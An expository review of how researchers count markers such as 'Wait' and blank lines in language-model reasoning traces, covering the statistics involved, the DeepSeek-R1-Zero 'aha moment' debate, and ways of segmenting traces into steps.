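# Inferring mechanisms from token statistics in the reasoning traces of language models

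## Reasoning traces, their markers, and what can be counted in them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. On a hard competition problem, the trace can run to more than ten thousand tokens (pieces of text, often a word long). Common items in traces include "Wait", "Alternatively", blank lines, and the marker that ends the working. Traces read like a person thinking aloud, so researchers count these items, correlate them with each other and with right and wrong answers, and draw conclusions about how the models reason. Counting the items is easy, but it is much harder to infer the process that produced the text from the counts.

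### How a model writes a trace

Tokens come from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words are split into several. The standard way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. The University of Washington lecture *Tokenization* describes an algorithm that starts with single characters, counts adjacent pairs in a large collection of documents, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

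To generate text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. For example, after "So long and thanks for", a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

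The model produces its trace in the same way. Developers train it to put its working between special tokens, which the surrounding software uses to separate the working from the answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher stresses in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that the text between these tokens is ordinary. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for instance, one marker routes text to an "analysis" channel and another to a "final" channel, and the same model writes both.

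Outsiders often cannot see a model's full reasoning trace. According to the 2026 TalTech lecture *Reasoning in LLMs*, OpenAI bills developers for reasoning tokens without returning them and Google returns compressed summaries, while open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 expose the full trace. Most academic work therefore uses open-weight models, and its findings may not apply to hidden traces.

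### Delimiters and discourse markers

A delimiter is a token or string that separates parts of a trace, such as the end-of-thinking marker or a blank line. *EchoRL* (2026), a paper on a training method that splits traces at newlines, notes that two newlines in a row often form a single token, number 271, in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The model therefore assigns the blank line a probability at every position, just as it does a word, and an experimenter can count it, ban it or inspect the network's internal state where it occurs.

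Discourse markers are words that signal how the next passage relates to the last, such as "So" or "Therefore". Reflection markers are those that express doubt or introduce rechecking, such as "Wait" and "Hmm". *ATTNPO* (2026), another training paper, groups such phrases differently, into confusion ("Wait"), progression ("First") and summary ("Therefore").

In the short invented trace below, a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. A start-of-thinking marker comes before row 1, blank lines separate the rows, and an end-of-thinking marker follows row 6. The last column uses the four segment types from *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a study of how traces move between kinds of step.

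| | Text | Opening marker | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the numbers from 1 to 100 that 3 or 5 divides. | none | Setup |
| 2 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so 53 in all. | none | Computation |
| 3 | Wait, 15 and 30 are on both lists. There are 6 such numbers. | "Wait" (reflection) | Verification |
| 4 | So 53 − 6 = 47. | "So" | Computation |
| 5 | Alternatively, every run of 15 numbers has 7, which makes 42 up to 90. Another 5 lie between 91 and 100, and 42 + 5 = 47. | "Alternatively" | Verification |
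| 6 | Therefore the answer is 47. | "Therefore" | Final answer |

Even in this trace, the number of segments depends on how the analyst splits the text. Splitting at blank lines gives six, splitting at full stops gives eight, and splitting only at "Wait" and "Alternatively" gives three. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping traces early, lists several methods and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. Word counts also depend on spelling. A case-sensitive search for "So" finds one match above, and a search that ignores capitals finds two. To trace the history of "wait", *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) converts the tokens back to plain text and matches every spelling of the word, since the variants can be separate tokens.

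### The basic statistics

The simplest statistic is relative frequency, which is the count of an item divided by the length of the text, usually given per 1,000 tokens. Raw counts are misleading when traces differ in length, because longer traces tend to contain more of any item.

Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, among them 50 blank lines and 20 cases of "Wait", and that 18 of the 20 come straight after a blank line. A conditional probability is the share of cases of one thing in which another also holds, and there are two of them here:

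P(blank line just before, given "Wait") = 18/20 = 90%

P("Wait" comes next, given a blank line) = 18/50 = 36%

Both figures are based on the same 18 cases, and people easily confuse them. The first is realistic, since *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) cites about 90% for "Wait" on a set of competition problems. But it doesn't show that a blank line usually leads to a "Wait". In the example, 32 of the 50 blank lines lead to something else.

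Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two items occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

If "Wait" fell at random, it would follow 2% of the 50 blank lines, or one on average. In the trace, it follows 18. The ratio of observed to expected frequency is 0.018 / (0.05 × 0.02) = 18, and its base-2 logarithm, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is about 4.2 bits. PMI is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish the share of "Wait"s that follow a blank line (90%) from the share of blank lines followed by "Wait" (36%).

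It has two further weaknesses. First, it can give rare items high scores on very little evidence. A word that appears once in the trace, and happens to follow a blank line, scores log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, which is higher than the score for "Wait". Second, its chance rate is based on all tokens, most of which could not open a sentence, as "Wait" nearly always does. If the trace has 100 sentences, half of which begin after a blank line, and every "Wait" opens a sentence, then a randomly chosen sentence opener follows a blank line 50% of the time. Against that rate, the figure for "Wait" is 1.8 times chance instead of 18, so most of the apparent link came from where sentences start.

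Token entropy describes a position in the trace just before the model writes the next token. It is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all tokens in the vocabulary. If the four continuations of "So long and thanks for" were the only ones possible, the entropy would be 1.75 bits. Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, and a 99% favourite with a single rival gives 0.08. Computing it takes the model's probabilities, so the text alone is not enough. High entropy also need not mean that much hangs on the choice, because the candidates could be "So", "Thus" and "Hence".

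A transition table extends conditional probability to whole segments. For each type of segment, the analyst counts how often each type follows it and divides by the total number of transitions out of it. In the invented trace, verification follows computation both times, while computation and the final answer each follow verification once. Chang and colleagues built such a table from the traces of four small open-weight models on four benchmarks. They split the traces at blank lines and had another language model label the segments.

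| From / to | Final answer | Setup | Computation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.466 | 0.076 | 0.131 | 0.326 |
| Setup | 0.038 | 0.419 | 0.445 | 0.098 |
| Computation | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.715 | 0.147 |
| Verification | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.320 | 0.438 |

Computation is less common after verification (0.320, in the last row) than it is overall, since the table implies that about 50% of all segments in a long trace are computation. This complicates reading the 0.320 as evidence that checking triggers new computation, which Chang and colleagues suggest it often does. The more notable pattern is that verification follows verification 44% of the time, against a long-run share of 24%.

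### Forced answering, suppression and resampling

All of these statistics describe output that nobody interfered with. Three experiments recur in which researchers do interfere.

In forced answering, the researcher cuts the trace short, adds the end-of-thinking marker and reads off the answer the model then gives. On the invented trace, a cut after row 2 would probably yield 53 and a cut after row 4 would yield 47. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of a trace, adding a suffix such as "the final answer is" to make the model answer at once. They then looked for the sentence with the largest jump in the model's confidence. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, that jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. It came 43–68% of the way through this model's traces, depending on the benchmark, and 13–23%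 of the way through those of Google's Gemma 4 26B. The researchers dropped every case in which the model was right without any working, so the sample leans towards traces where the working mattered.

Other definitions place the commitment point elsewhere. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once cutting the trace there or anywhere later gives the correct answer, which tends to happen near the end of the trace. The tasks also differ, so the definition may not explain all of the difference in where commitment occurs. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts traces at fixed percentages and finds that accuracy and commitment rise consistently as the model gets more of its trace. Individual traces could still jump suddenly, because an average over many traces that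 jump at different places will look smooth.

Suppression means setting a token's probability to zero during generation. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* by changing the token's score to a large negative number before the software converts scores into probabilities. The other tokens' probabilities then rise proportionally. If "Wait" had a probability of 0.36, banning it would raise a token at 0.32 to 0.50. They searched each model's vocabulary for every token that contained a listed keyword, then removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". The list includes "but", "now", "other" and "any", so the ban covers much more than words that express doubt. The model can still recheck its work in different words, and Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes did. If accuracy doesn't fall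 under such a ban, the model didn't need the banned words, but it may still have needed to recheck its work.

Researchers use resampling to estimate what would have happened if a trace had gone differently. They keep the trace up to some point, generate many continuations from there, and examine the distribution of final answers. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) generated 100 continuations with a given sentence in place and 100 without it, then compared the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. When the model replaced the missing sentence with a near-copy, the comparison was not very informative, so the study kept only continuations whose replacement differed in meaning. The method takes a lot of compute, since the traces averaged 144 sentences and each trace therefore needed roughly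 14,400 continuations. The study covered 20 traces from one model.

Forced answering and resampling can rank the same sentences differently. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations moved the answer most under forced answering, while planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty mattered more under resampling. Their explanation is that a calculation may shift the immediate answer even though it was already determined once the model wrote down its plan. Forced answering doesn't capture this effect of the plan, because the model has to answer before carrying it out.

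### Five kinds of claim

A statistic about markers can support several different claims, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Forecasting is the least demanding use of token statistics, because a forecast can be good even if the words have no causal effect. Chang and colleagues found that verification leads back to computation 5.9 percentage points more often in correct traces than in incorrect ones. To use this pattern as a forecast, researchers would have to show that it predicts correctness on new traces, and does so better than simple predictors such as trace length or problem difficulty. Difficulty may explain some of the difference, because the figure pools easy and hard benchmarks.

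A claim about location says where something happens in a trace based on a marker, for example that the model's answer changes where "Wait" appears. Testing such a claim requires a measure of the event that does not depend on the marker, taken both where the marker appears and where it doesn't. The confidence jump used by Scalena and colleagues is one such measure.

A correlation, however strong, can't establish that writing a token changes what follows. Hard problems, for example, may produce both more "Wait" tokens and more wrong answers. Testing for an effect requires adding or removing the token and comparing the outcomes. Wang and colleagues did this by banning reflection markers, which shortened the traces, mostly with little loss of accuracy.

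An internal mechanism is the computation in the network that produces a token or uses it. Bogdan and colleagues studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and found some that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often plans and expressions of doubt. Disabling those heads reduced accuracy more than disabling others at random. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell whether the model had reached its final answer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene on the network, as Bogdan and colleagues did, to find out whether the model uses it.

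Finally, some claims concern training origin, or how a habit got into the model. A finished model is poor evidence for these claims. Better evidence comes from giving the same problems to versions saved at different stages of training. Kou and colleagues did this with OLMo-3, whose developers released the intermediate versions. "Wait" occurred 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after the next, whose data included reasoning traces. The comparison shows at which stage the habit appeared, but not which documents were responsible. Identifying those would require training runs with and without them.

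### Why a trace need not describe the computation behind it

It would be convenient to skip all this and read the mechanism off the page: the model wrote "Wait, let me check", so it stopped and checked. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain why that does not follow. They treat the model as a function M that takes the whole text so far, S, and returns one more token:

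S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = S₍ₖ₎ followed by M(S₍ₖ₎)

Only the text passes from one round to the next. Models store intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute them all from the tokens. The trace is therefore the state of the process, in the computer science sense of the information it needs to continue.

One analogy for a reasoning trace is a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. The person would write whatever helps them continue after the reset, which might be a result without the steps that led to it, or private shorthand that an observer would misread.

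They illustrate both possibilities with the Catalan numbers, a sequence where each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that computes them one at a time leaves 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 on the board. It needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but a reader cannot tell the formula from them, and a different program could write the same numbers. Another program might add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads. Its board would show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well. Similarly, "I need to reconsider this approach" could be a real self-check or work as something like a "branch point ahead" sign, a possibility that Levy and colleagues raise in a shorter version of the paper.

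This argument shows only that a model could use "Wait" as a code, not that any model does. Levy and colleagues note that learning from enormous amounts of ordinary language may push models to use words in something close to their usual sense, but they leave the question open. Their evidence for the gap between text and computation comes from experiments by others, in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers, or learned to write irrelevant traces and still answered correctly. Quanta Magazine describes another study, in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely hurt performance.

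On this account, the next round has only the tokens to work with, so a "Wait" can change everything after it without describing anything that happened before it. If intervening on the word changes the later text, that is good evidence that the word has an effect, but it does not show whether the model was in any sense doubting when it wrote the word.

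## The rise of "wait" during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned to write long traces during training without worked examples to imitate. Late in that training, the model began to write "wait" much more often. The developers took this as a sign that it had learned to reflect on its own work, and several later studies tested that interpretation.

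### How DeepSeek trained the model

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had only learned to continue text. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on examples of good answers before applying reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the team skipped the examples because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

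DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering and to put tags around each part. At every training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Simple programs then gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the tags, and the content of the reasoning earned no reward.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others to the same question:

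advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all of them use the tags properly, each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. A "Wait" in a correct response gets the same advantage as every other token in that response, even if it did not contribute to the correct answer.

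Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also became much longer.

### The word counts and the "aha moment"

The supplement to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports counts of ten reflective words during training: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Three human experts each proposed words, and the team merged their suggestions into this list. The combined count rose five- to sevenfold over training, but "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The team concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

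The list of ten words is broad because it includes "but" and "however", which often mark an ordinary contrast. "Wait" also seems to make up a small part of the total, since the scale of its chart runs to 1,400, while the scale for all ten words runs to 14,000. The two curves could therefore have different causes.

The "aha moment" is a passage in a single trace from partway through training. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared the equation twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation, with the same squaring step. DeepSeek-AI's excerpt ends before any answer, so a reader can't tell whether the pause helped.

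The team uses "aha moment" for both this passage and the sudden increase in "wait" during training, which it presents as clear evidence of the model's "self-evolution". But the passage comes from a single trace, so it doesn't explain a trend across thousands of steps, and the trend doesn't show that the passage was a real insight. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team cut back on anthropomorphic descriptions in response to peer review. In the supplement, the team still calls "wait" a reflective strategy.

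### Three explanations for a rising count

The number of times a word appears in a batch of traces is a product of three things:

count = number of traces × average length × rate per token

Suppose a batch of 512 traces averages 1,000 tokens per trace, and "wait" occurs 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The batch then contains 256 occurrences of "wait". If the average length grows to 8,000 tokens and the rate stays the same, a batch of 512 traces contains 2,048 occurrences, eight times as many.

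Longer traces are therefore one possible explanation. Another is that reinforcement learning amplified a habit that the base model had already picked up from its pretraining text. DeepSeek's reading is that training produced a new ability to notice and repair mistakes, with "wait" as its visible sign. The three explanations predict different results on three measurements:

| Explanation | Rate per token | Base model | Accuracy after the marker |
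|---|---|---|---|
| Longer traces | Stays flat | Writes the marker at the same rate | No change expected |
| Amplified habit | Rises | Already rechecks its work at times | May or may not improve |
| New ability | Rises | Hardly ever rechecks, even where a mistake calls for it | Rechecks repair more mistakes as training goes on |

More than one of them can be true at once, and the answer may differ between "wait" and the ten-word list.

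### Longer traces

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on length. It compares responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base and the finished R1-Zero on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The average length of correct responses grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and that of incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206, both increases of about eightfold.

The count of the ten reflective words rose five- to sevenfold, no more than this eightfold growth in response length. The comparison is rough, because the DeepSeek team may have counted words on different problems. The average length across all responses also probably grew less than eightfold, since R1-Zero gets more problems right as training proceeds and correct responses are shorter. Even so, longer responses could account for the whole rise in the count, and the ten words may be no more common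 per token than before.

Length is a much weaker explanation for "wait". An eightfold increase in length would turn 10 cases into 80, but the count climbed from almost nothing to large spikes on a scale of 1,400, so the rate per token almost certainly went up.

The timing of the spikes also complicates DeepSeek's account. The spikes in "wait" came after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both length and performance to this change. A response that is cut off before it answers earns no reward for accuracy, so the old limit would have discouraged long rechecking on hard problems. Raising the limit may have made such rechecking more likely to earn a reward. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the growth in thinking time solely to the model's own adaptation, which is hard to reconcile with a jump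 that followed a change of settings.

The growth in length may come partly from the training formula. Liu and colleagues point out that the original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong response of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets, which favours longer responses when the model is wrong. When they removed this division, along with a second normalisation, wrong responses stopped getting progressively longer.

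It's unclear how much this mattered for R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and doesn't show the division. Incorrect responses were also about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training. A bias that mainly lengthened wrong answers should have increased that ratio.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

If reflection first appeared during training, the base model should show little of it. Liu and colleagues tested six base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which they prompted in R1-Zero's format. They searched 40,000 responses per model for phrases such as "recheck", "think again" and "double-check", and had GPT-4o-mini separately judge whether each response contained self-reflection. Because both methods make mistakes, they counted a response only if the two agreed. In one response,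 for example, the search matched "check again", which was only a step in a procedure for trying successive values of k.

Nearly all the models, including V3-Base, reflected on some questions, but the phrases they used most differed by family. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which the DeepSeek models never did, while Llama models tended to use "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data are responsible. One V3-Base response to a question about Pascal's triangle includes a passage that reads like something from an internet forum, "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gives a correct formula.

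These counts have two limits as a baseline for the DeepSeek curve. They give no starting rate for "wait", which Liu and colleagues left off their list because it produced too many false positives. Liu and colleagues also marked a question as reflective if any of eight responses reflected. If 5% of responses reflected, independently of each other, about 34% of questions would be marked. The results show that reflection was present before reinforcement learning, but they can make it look more common than it was.

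DeepSeek's description of the pretraining data fits the habit explanation. According to the Nature supplement, the data for V3-Base consisted of web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text. But some of the pages contained answers generated by OpenAI models, and the team concludes that V3-Base had been trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces. The team describes reinforcement learning as picking out and strengthening good solutions from those the base model could already produce.

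*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily such a habit can be brought out. On MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 MATH problems, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 0.6% of cases, while the fine-tuned model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did so in almost all. When the base model was given traces from the fine-tuned model, each cut just before a "wait", and continued from there, it reflected in 18.6% of cases, about 31 times its normal rate.

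The base model could thus produce reflection without further training when given text that reflection would naturally follow. This counts against the idea that the behaviour was wholly new. The result doesn't show that the model had noticed a mistake, since the borrowed text was also written in the style of a reasoning model, and a base model tends to continue a style. A useful control would cut the same traces where the fine-tuned model carried on without a "wait". If the base model produced reflection just as often there, it would be following the style.

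Zhu and colleagues found some evidence that the model's internal state differs between the two situations. They compared its activity at tokens just before a "wait" with that at identical tokens, such as full stops, that were not followed by reflection, and the two groups separated clearly. They also used the average difference between the groups to increase or decrease reflection without changing the prompt.

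The fine-tuned model that Zhu and colleagues tested provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, though. It was trained to imitate responses that DeepSeek had generated with a larger model, and other models have picked up marker patterns from only about 1,000 examples. Comparing it with the base model they tested also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the Nature supplement lists a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as the fine-tuned model's starting point.

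### Whether changing course helps

A habit that training amplified could still be useful. To see whether reflection went with better answers in R1-Zero, Liu and colleagues took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, generated 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate, which is about what one would expect if reflection made no difference. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but it can't show how reflection affected accuracy, because a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is already going badly. Liu and colleagues also say that reflection may have helped during training by leading the model to explore more solutions.

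d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the largest study of the question, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. They also trained two larger models on mathematics. Every 50 training steps, they tested the current version on a fixed set of problems, sampling eight responses per problem at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the output is). This produced over a million traces.

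D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy, which they call shifts, instead of counting words. A trace contained a shift only if it had a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its plan. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of similar training on other base models, likewise supplements keywords with GPT-4o's labels for behaviours such as backtracking and verification. Such labels are better than raw counts, but people don't agree very well on what a shift is. On a validation set of 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed closely with the majority judgment of human annotators (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but pairs of annotators averaged only 0.42.

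| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shifts were rare, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that they did not become more frequent or more useful as the model trained. In mathematics, traces with a shift were less accurate throughout training.

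Pooled over all three tasks, the small model was right in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of those without. This gap mostly reflects which task produced the shifts, since about 83% of them came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the gap is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to about 8 when traces are compared only with others on the same problem. More than half of the mathematics gap therefore came from shifts being more common on hard problems. The remaining 8 points could still arise because failing attempts prompt shifts. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more often correct, but this advantage was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment.

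D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also define an "aha moment" strictly. All earlier versions of the model must have mostly failed on a problem and rarely produced a shift on it, and in the current version, traces with a shift must succeed more often than traces overall. With fairly lenient thresholds and the highest temperature, 92 of 16,000 pairs of mathematics problem and model version qualified. Some of these are doubtful. In one printed example, only one of eight traces contained a shift, and it was also the only correct one, which could easily be luck.

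Telling a model to reconsider had a different effect from spontaneous shifts. A second pass with an added "Wait, we need to reconsider" raised the small Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics from 32% to 41%, and the 7B model also improved. Llama's accuracy fell by about 4 points. An instruction to reconsider can therefore help some models, but these results don't show that a spontaneous "wait" also helps.

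The study is weaker evidence about R1-Zero itself. Its models were already instruction-tuned, not base models. They trained for at most 1,000 steps, whereas R1-Zero hardly used "wait" before step 4,000. Their mathematics responses were limited to 750 tokens, which left little room to reconsider an answer. The crossword prompt also instructed the model to begin with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so some of the markers there appeared because the prompt required them.

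D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested the finished DeepSeek-R1, which went through more training stages than R1-Zero. Shifts appear in about 5% of its MATH-500 traces according to their tables, but in at most 0.25% according to their text. The model solved only about half of the problems in their tests, compared with 97.3% in DeepSeek's evaluation. A likely reason is the tight length limit in the prompt, which would also have suppressed the long rechecking R1 is known for.

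The evidence suggests that R1-Zero's "wait" came from a habit that training amplified, and that longer responses account for much of the rise in the other words. It doesn't show whether training also made the rechecks better. Testing that would require versions saved throughout R1-Zero's training, all run on the same problems with the same length limit. Counts per 1,000 tokens, like those Kou and colleagues made for OLMo-3, would separate rate from length. To measure whether rechecking improved, researchers could give every version the same partial solutions, some containing a planted mistake, and sample new continuations. The results would support DeepSeek's reading if later versions repaired more of the mistakes after writing "wait", and did so more often than when the word was banned.

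## The blank line read as the boundary of a reasoning step

"Wait" usually opens a new paragraph in a trace, and some studies infer from this that a reasoning model chooses its next step at the blank line. If they are right, blank lines divide a trace into its actual reasoning steps. Many studies split traces at blank lines, so whether this inference is correct also matters for results unrelated to "Wait".

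### How often "Wait" follows a blank line

According to *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, about 90% of "Wait"s and over 92% of "Alternatively"s follow a blank line. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Thinking*, collected the underlying data. They took traces on MATH-500 problems and listed the ten tokens that most often came just before each word. Adding up every listed token that contains a blank line gives these shares for four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen:

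| Model size | "Wait" after a blank line | "Alternatively" after a blank line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 76% | 74% |
| 7B | 77% | 95% |
| 14B | 79% | 92% |
| 32B | 81% | 95% |

The 90% figure for "Wait" is therefore too high. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* itself gives 81% in a table, where the shares for that word add up to 109%, so the higher number is probably a mistake.

The pattern also doesn't hold for every reflection marker. Yang and colleagues write that blank lines dominate before "Hmm" too, but in their own counts for the 32B model, only 30% of cases follow a blank line. Another 69% follow a space, which usually means the middle of a paragraph. This somewhat weakens the idea of a pause at the blank line, since "Hmm" suggests a pause more than either of the other words does.

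All four models learned to imitate responses from the same larger DeepSeek model, so they could have copied its paragraphing along with its reasoning. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern for "Wait" in reasoning models from Alibaba, Microsoft and NVIDIA, though they list the tokens for these models without percentages. They caution that the cue may not be stable across models and training methods.

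### From a percentage to a pause

Yang and colleagues suggest that the blank line prompts the model to decide whether to reflect or carry on. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* goes further and describes it as a point where the model "naturally pauses" to determine its course. The model does not literally pause there, because it goes through the same layers of computation for every token and chooses a next token after each one. The claim must therefore be that choices about direction happen more at blank lines than elsewhere.

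The 81% can't establish this, because the reverse probability can be much lower. In one experiment in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, a 32B model wrote the first token after every blank line and a 7B model wrote the rest of the paragraph. The 32B model wrote "Wait" 8.75% of the time and "Alternatively" 2.82% of the time. The setup and problems differ from those of Yang and colleagues, so the figures can't be combined exactly, but most blank lines are followed by something other than a change of course.

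Ordinary formatting would produce the same percentages. If a model has learned from its training text to start a new paragraph for each new point and to open a recheck with "Wait", most "Wait"s will follow a blank line, whatever caused the recheck. The 81% would be striking only if a much smaller share of all sentences opened a paragraph, and Yang and colleagues don't report that share.

In a case analysis, they split example responses at blank lines and find that the first sentence of a segment often contains a word such as "wait" or "yes". But this is the same correlation in more detail. A more informative experiment would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same traces, one with the blank lines and one with spaces in their place. If the copy trained without blank lines rechecked its work as often and as successfully as the other, the blank lines would be only formatting.

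The success of methods that intervene at blank lines is weaker evidence than it seems that blank lines separate reasoning steps. In *Speculative Thinking*, a small model writes the trace, and a larger one takes over for a short stretch when the sentence after a blank line contains a word like "wait". With help from the 32B model, the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 83.2% to 89.4%. But the larger model wrote 19% of the output, and that much help might raise accuracy wherever in the trace it came. Yang and colleagues' reported ablations vary the list of cue words and other settings, but not the place of the handover.

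### A full stop and a blank line in one token

Byte-pair encoding merges pairs that often occur together, and a full stop followed by a blank line is a very common pair. The two form a single token in the Qwen-based models. In the 32B model's traces, this merged token came before 69.9% of "Wait"s, while the plain blank-line token came before only 1.7%. Other merged tokens combine a blank line with a preceding question mark, colon or closing bracket.

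A search for only the plain blank-line token would find about one in fifty of the blank lines that precede "Wait". If that token were banned, the model could still write nearly all of its usual paragraph breaks.

The merged token also affects the argument about a pause. After the last word of a sentence, the model chooses between a plain full stop and a full stop with a blank line attached, so it settles on a new paragraph before the sentence has ended. If it tends to start a new paragraph because a recheck is coming, then it had begun to change course before the blank line. Zhu and colleagues found that a model's internal activity just before a "wait" differs from its activity at identical tokens elsewhere. That finding is consistent with a change that began before the blank line, but also with a decision made at the blank line.

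### Ways to split a trace

In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use the blank line as a common and convenient delimiter to study traces that get stuck repeating themselves. They label a segment as repetitive if a separate text-comparison model finds it almost identical to an earlier one. Comparing every segment with all the earlier ones is too slow while the reasoning model is running, so they train a small classifier to read the network's internal activity once per segment, at the blank line. They only need regular checkpoints, so blank lines would work equally well even if they had nothing to do with reasoning steps.

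*Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) splits traces at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" instead of at blank lines, to capture places where the model might pause or change direction. A trace that contains none of the listed words counts as one step, however long it is. Every listed word opens a new step by definition, so data split this way can't be used to test whether those words mark real boundaries.

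Hammoud and colleagues had the model continue from the end of each segment and took the most common final answer, which raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on AIME 2024. Continuations from evenly spaced points might do the same, so this result doesn't establish that the segments are reasoning steps either.

Bogdan et al. and Scalena et al. split traces into sentences, which are finer segments and depend less on a model's paragraphing. Sentences also have problems, because full stops occur in decimals and abbreviations, and a long calculation may contain none.

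A fourth approach is to write a parser for a particular model. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of markers for each model by reading traces and asking GPT-5 Mini to extract keywords. Their parser splits at these markers, then merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters with the one after it.

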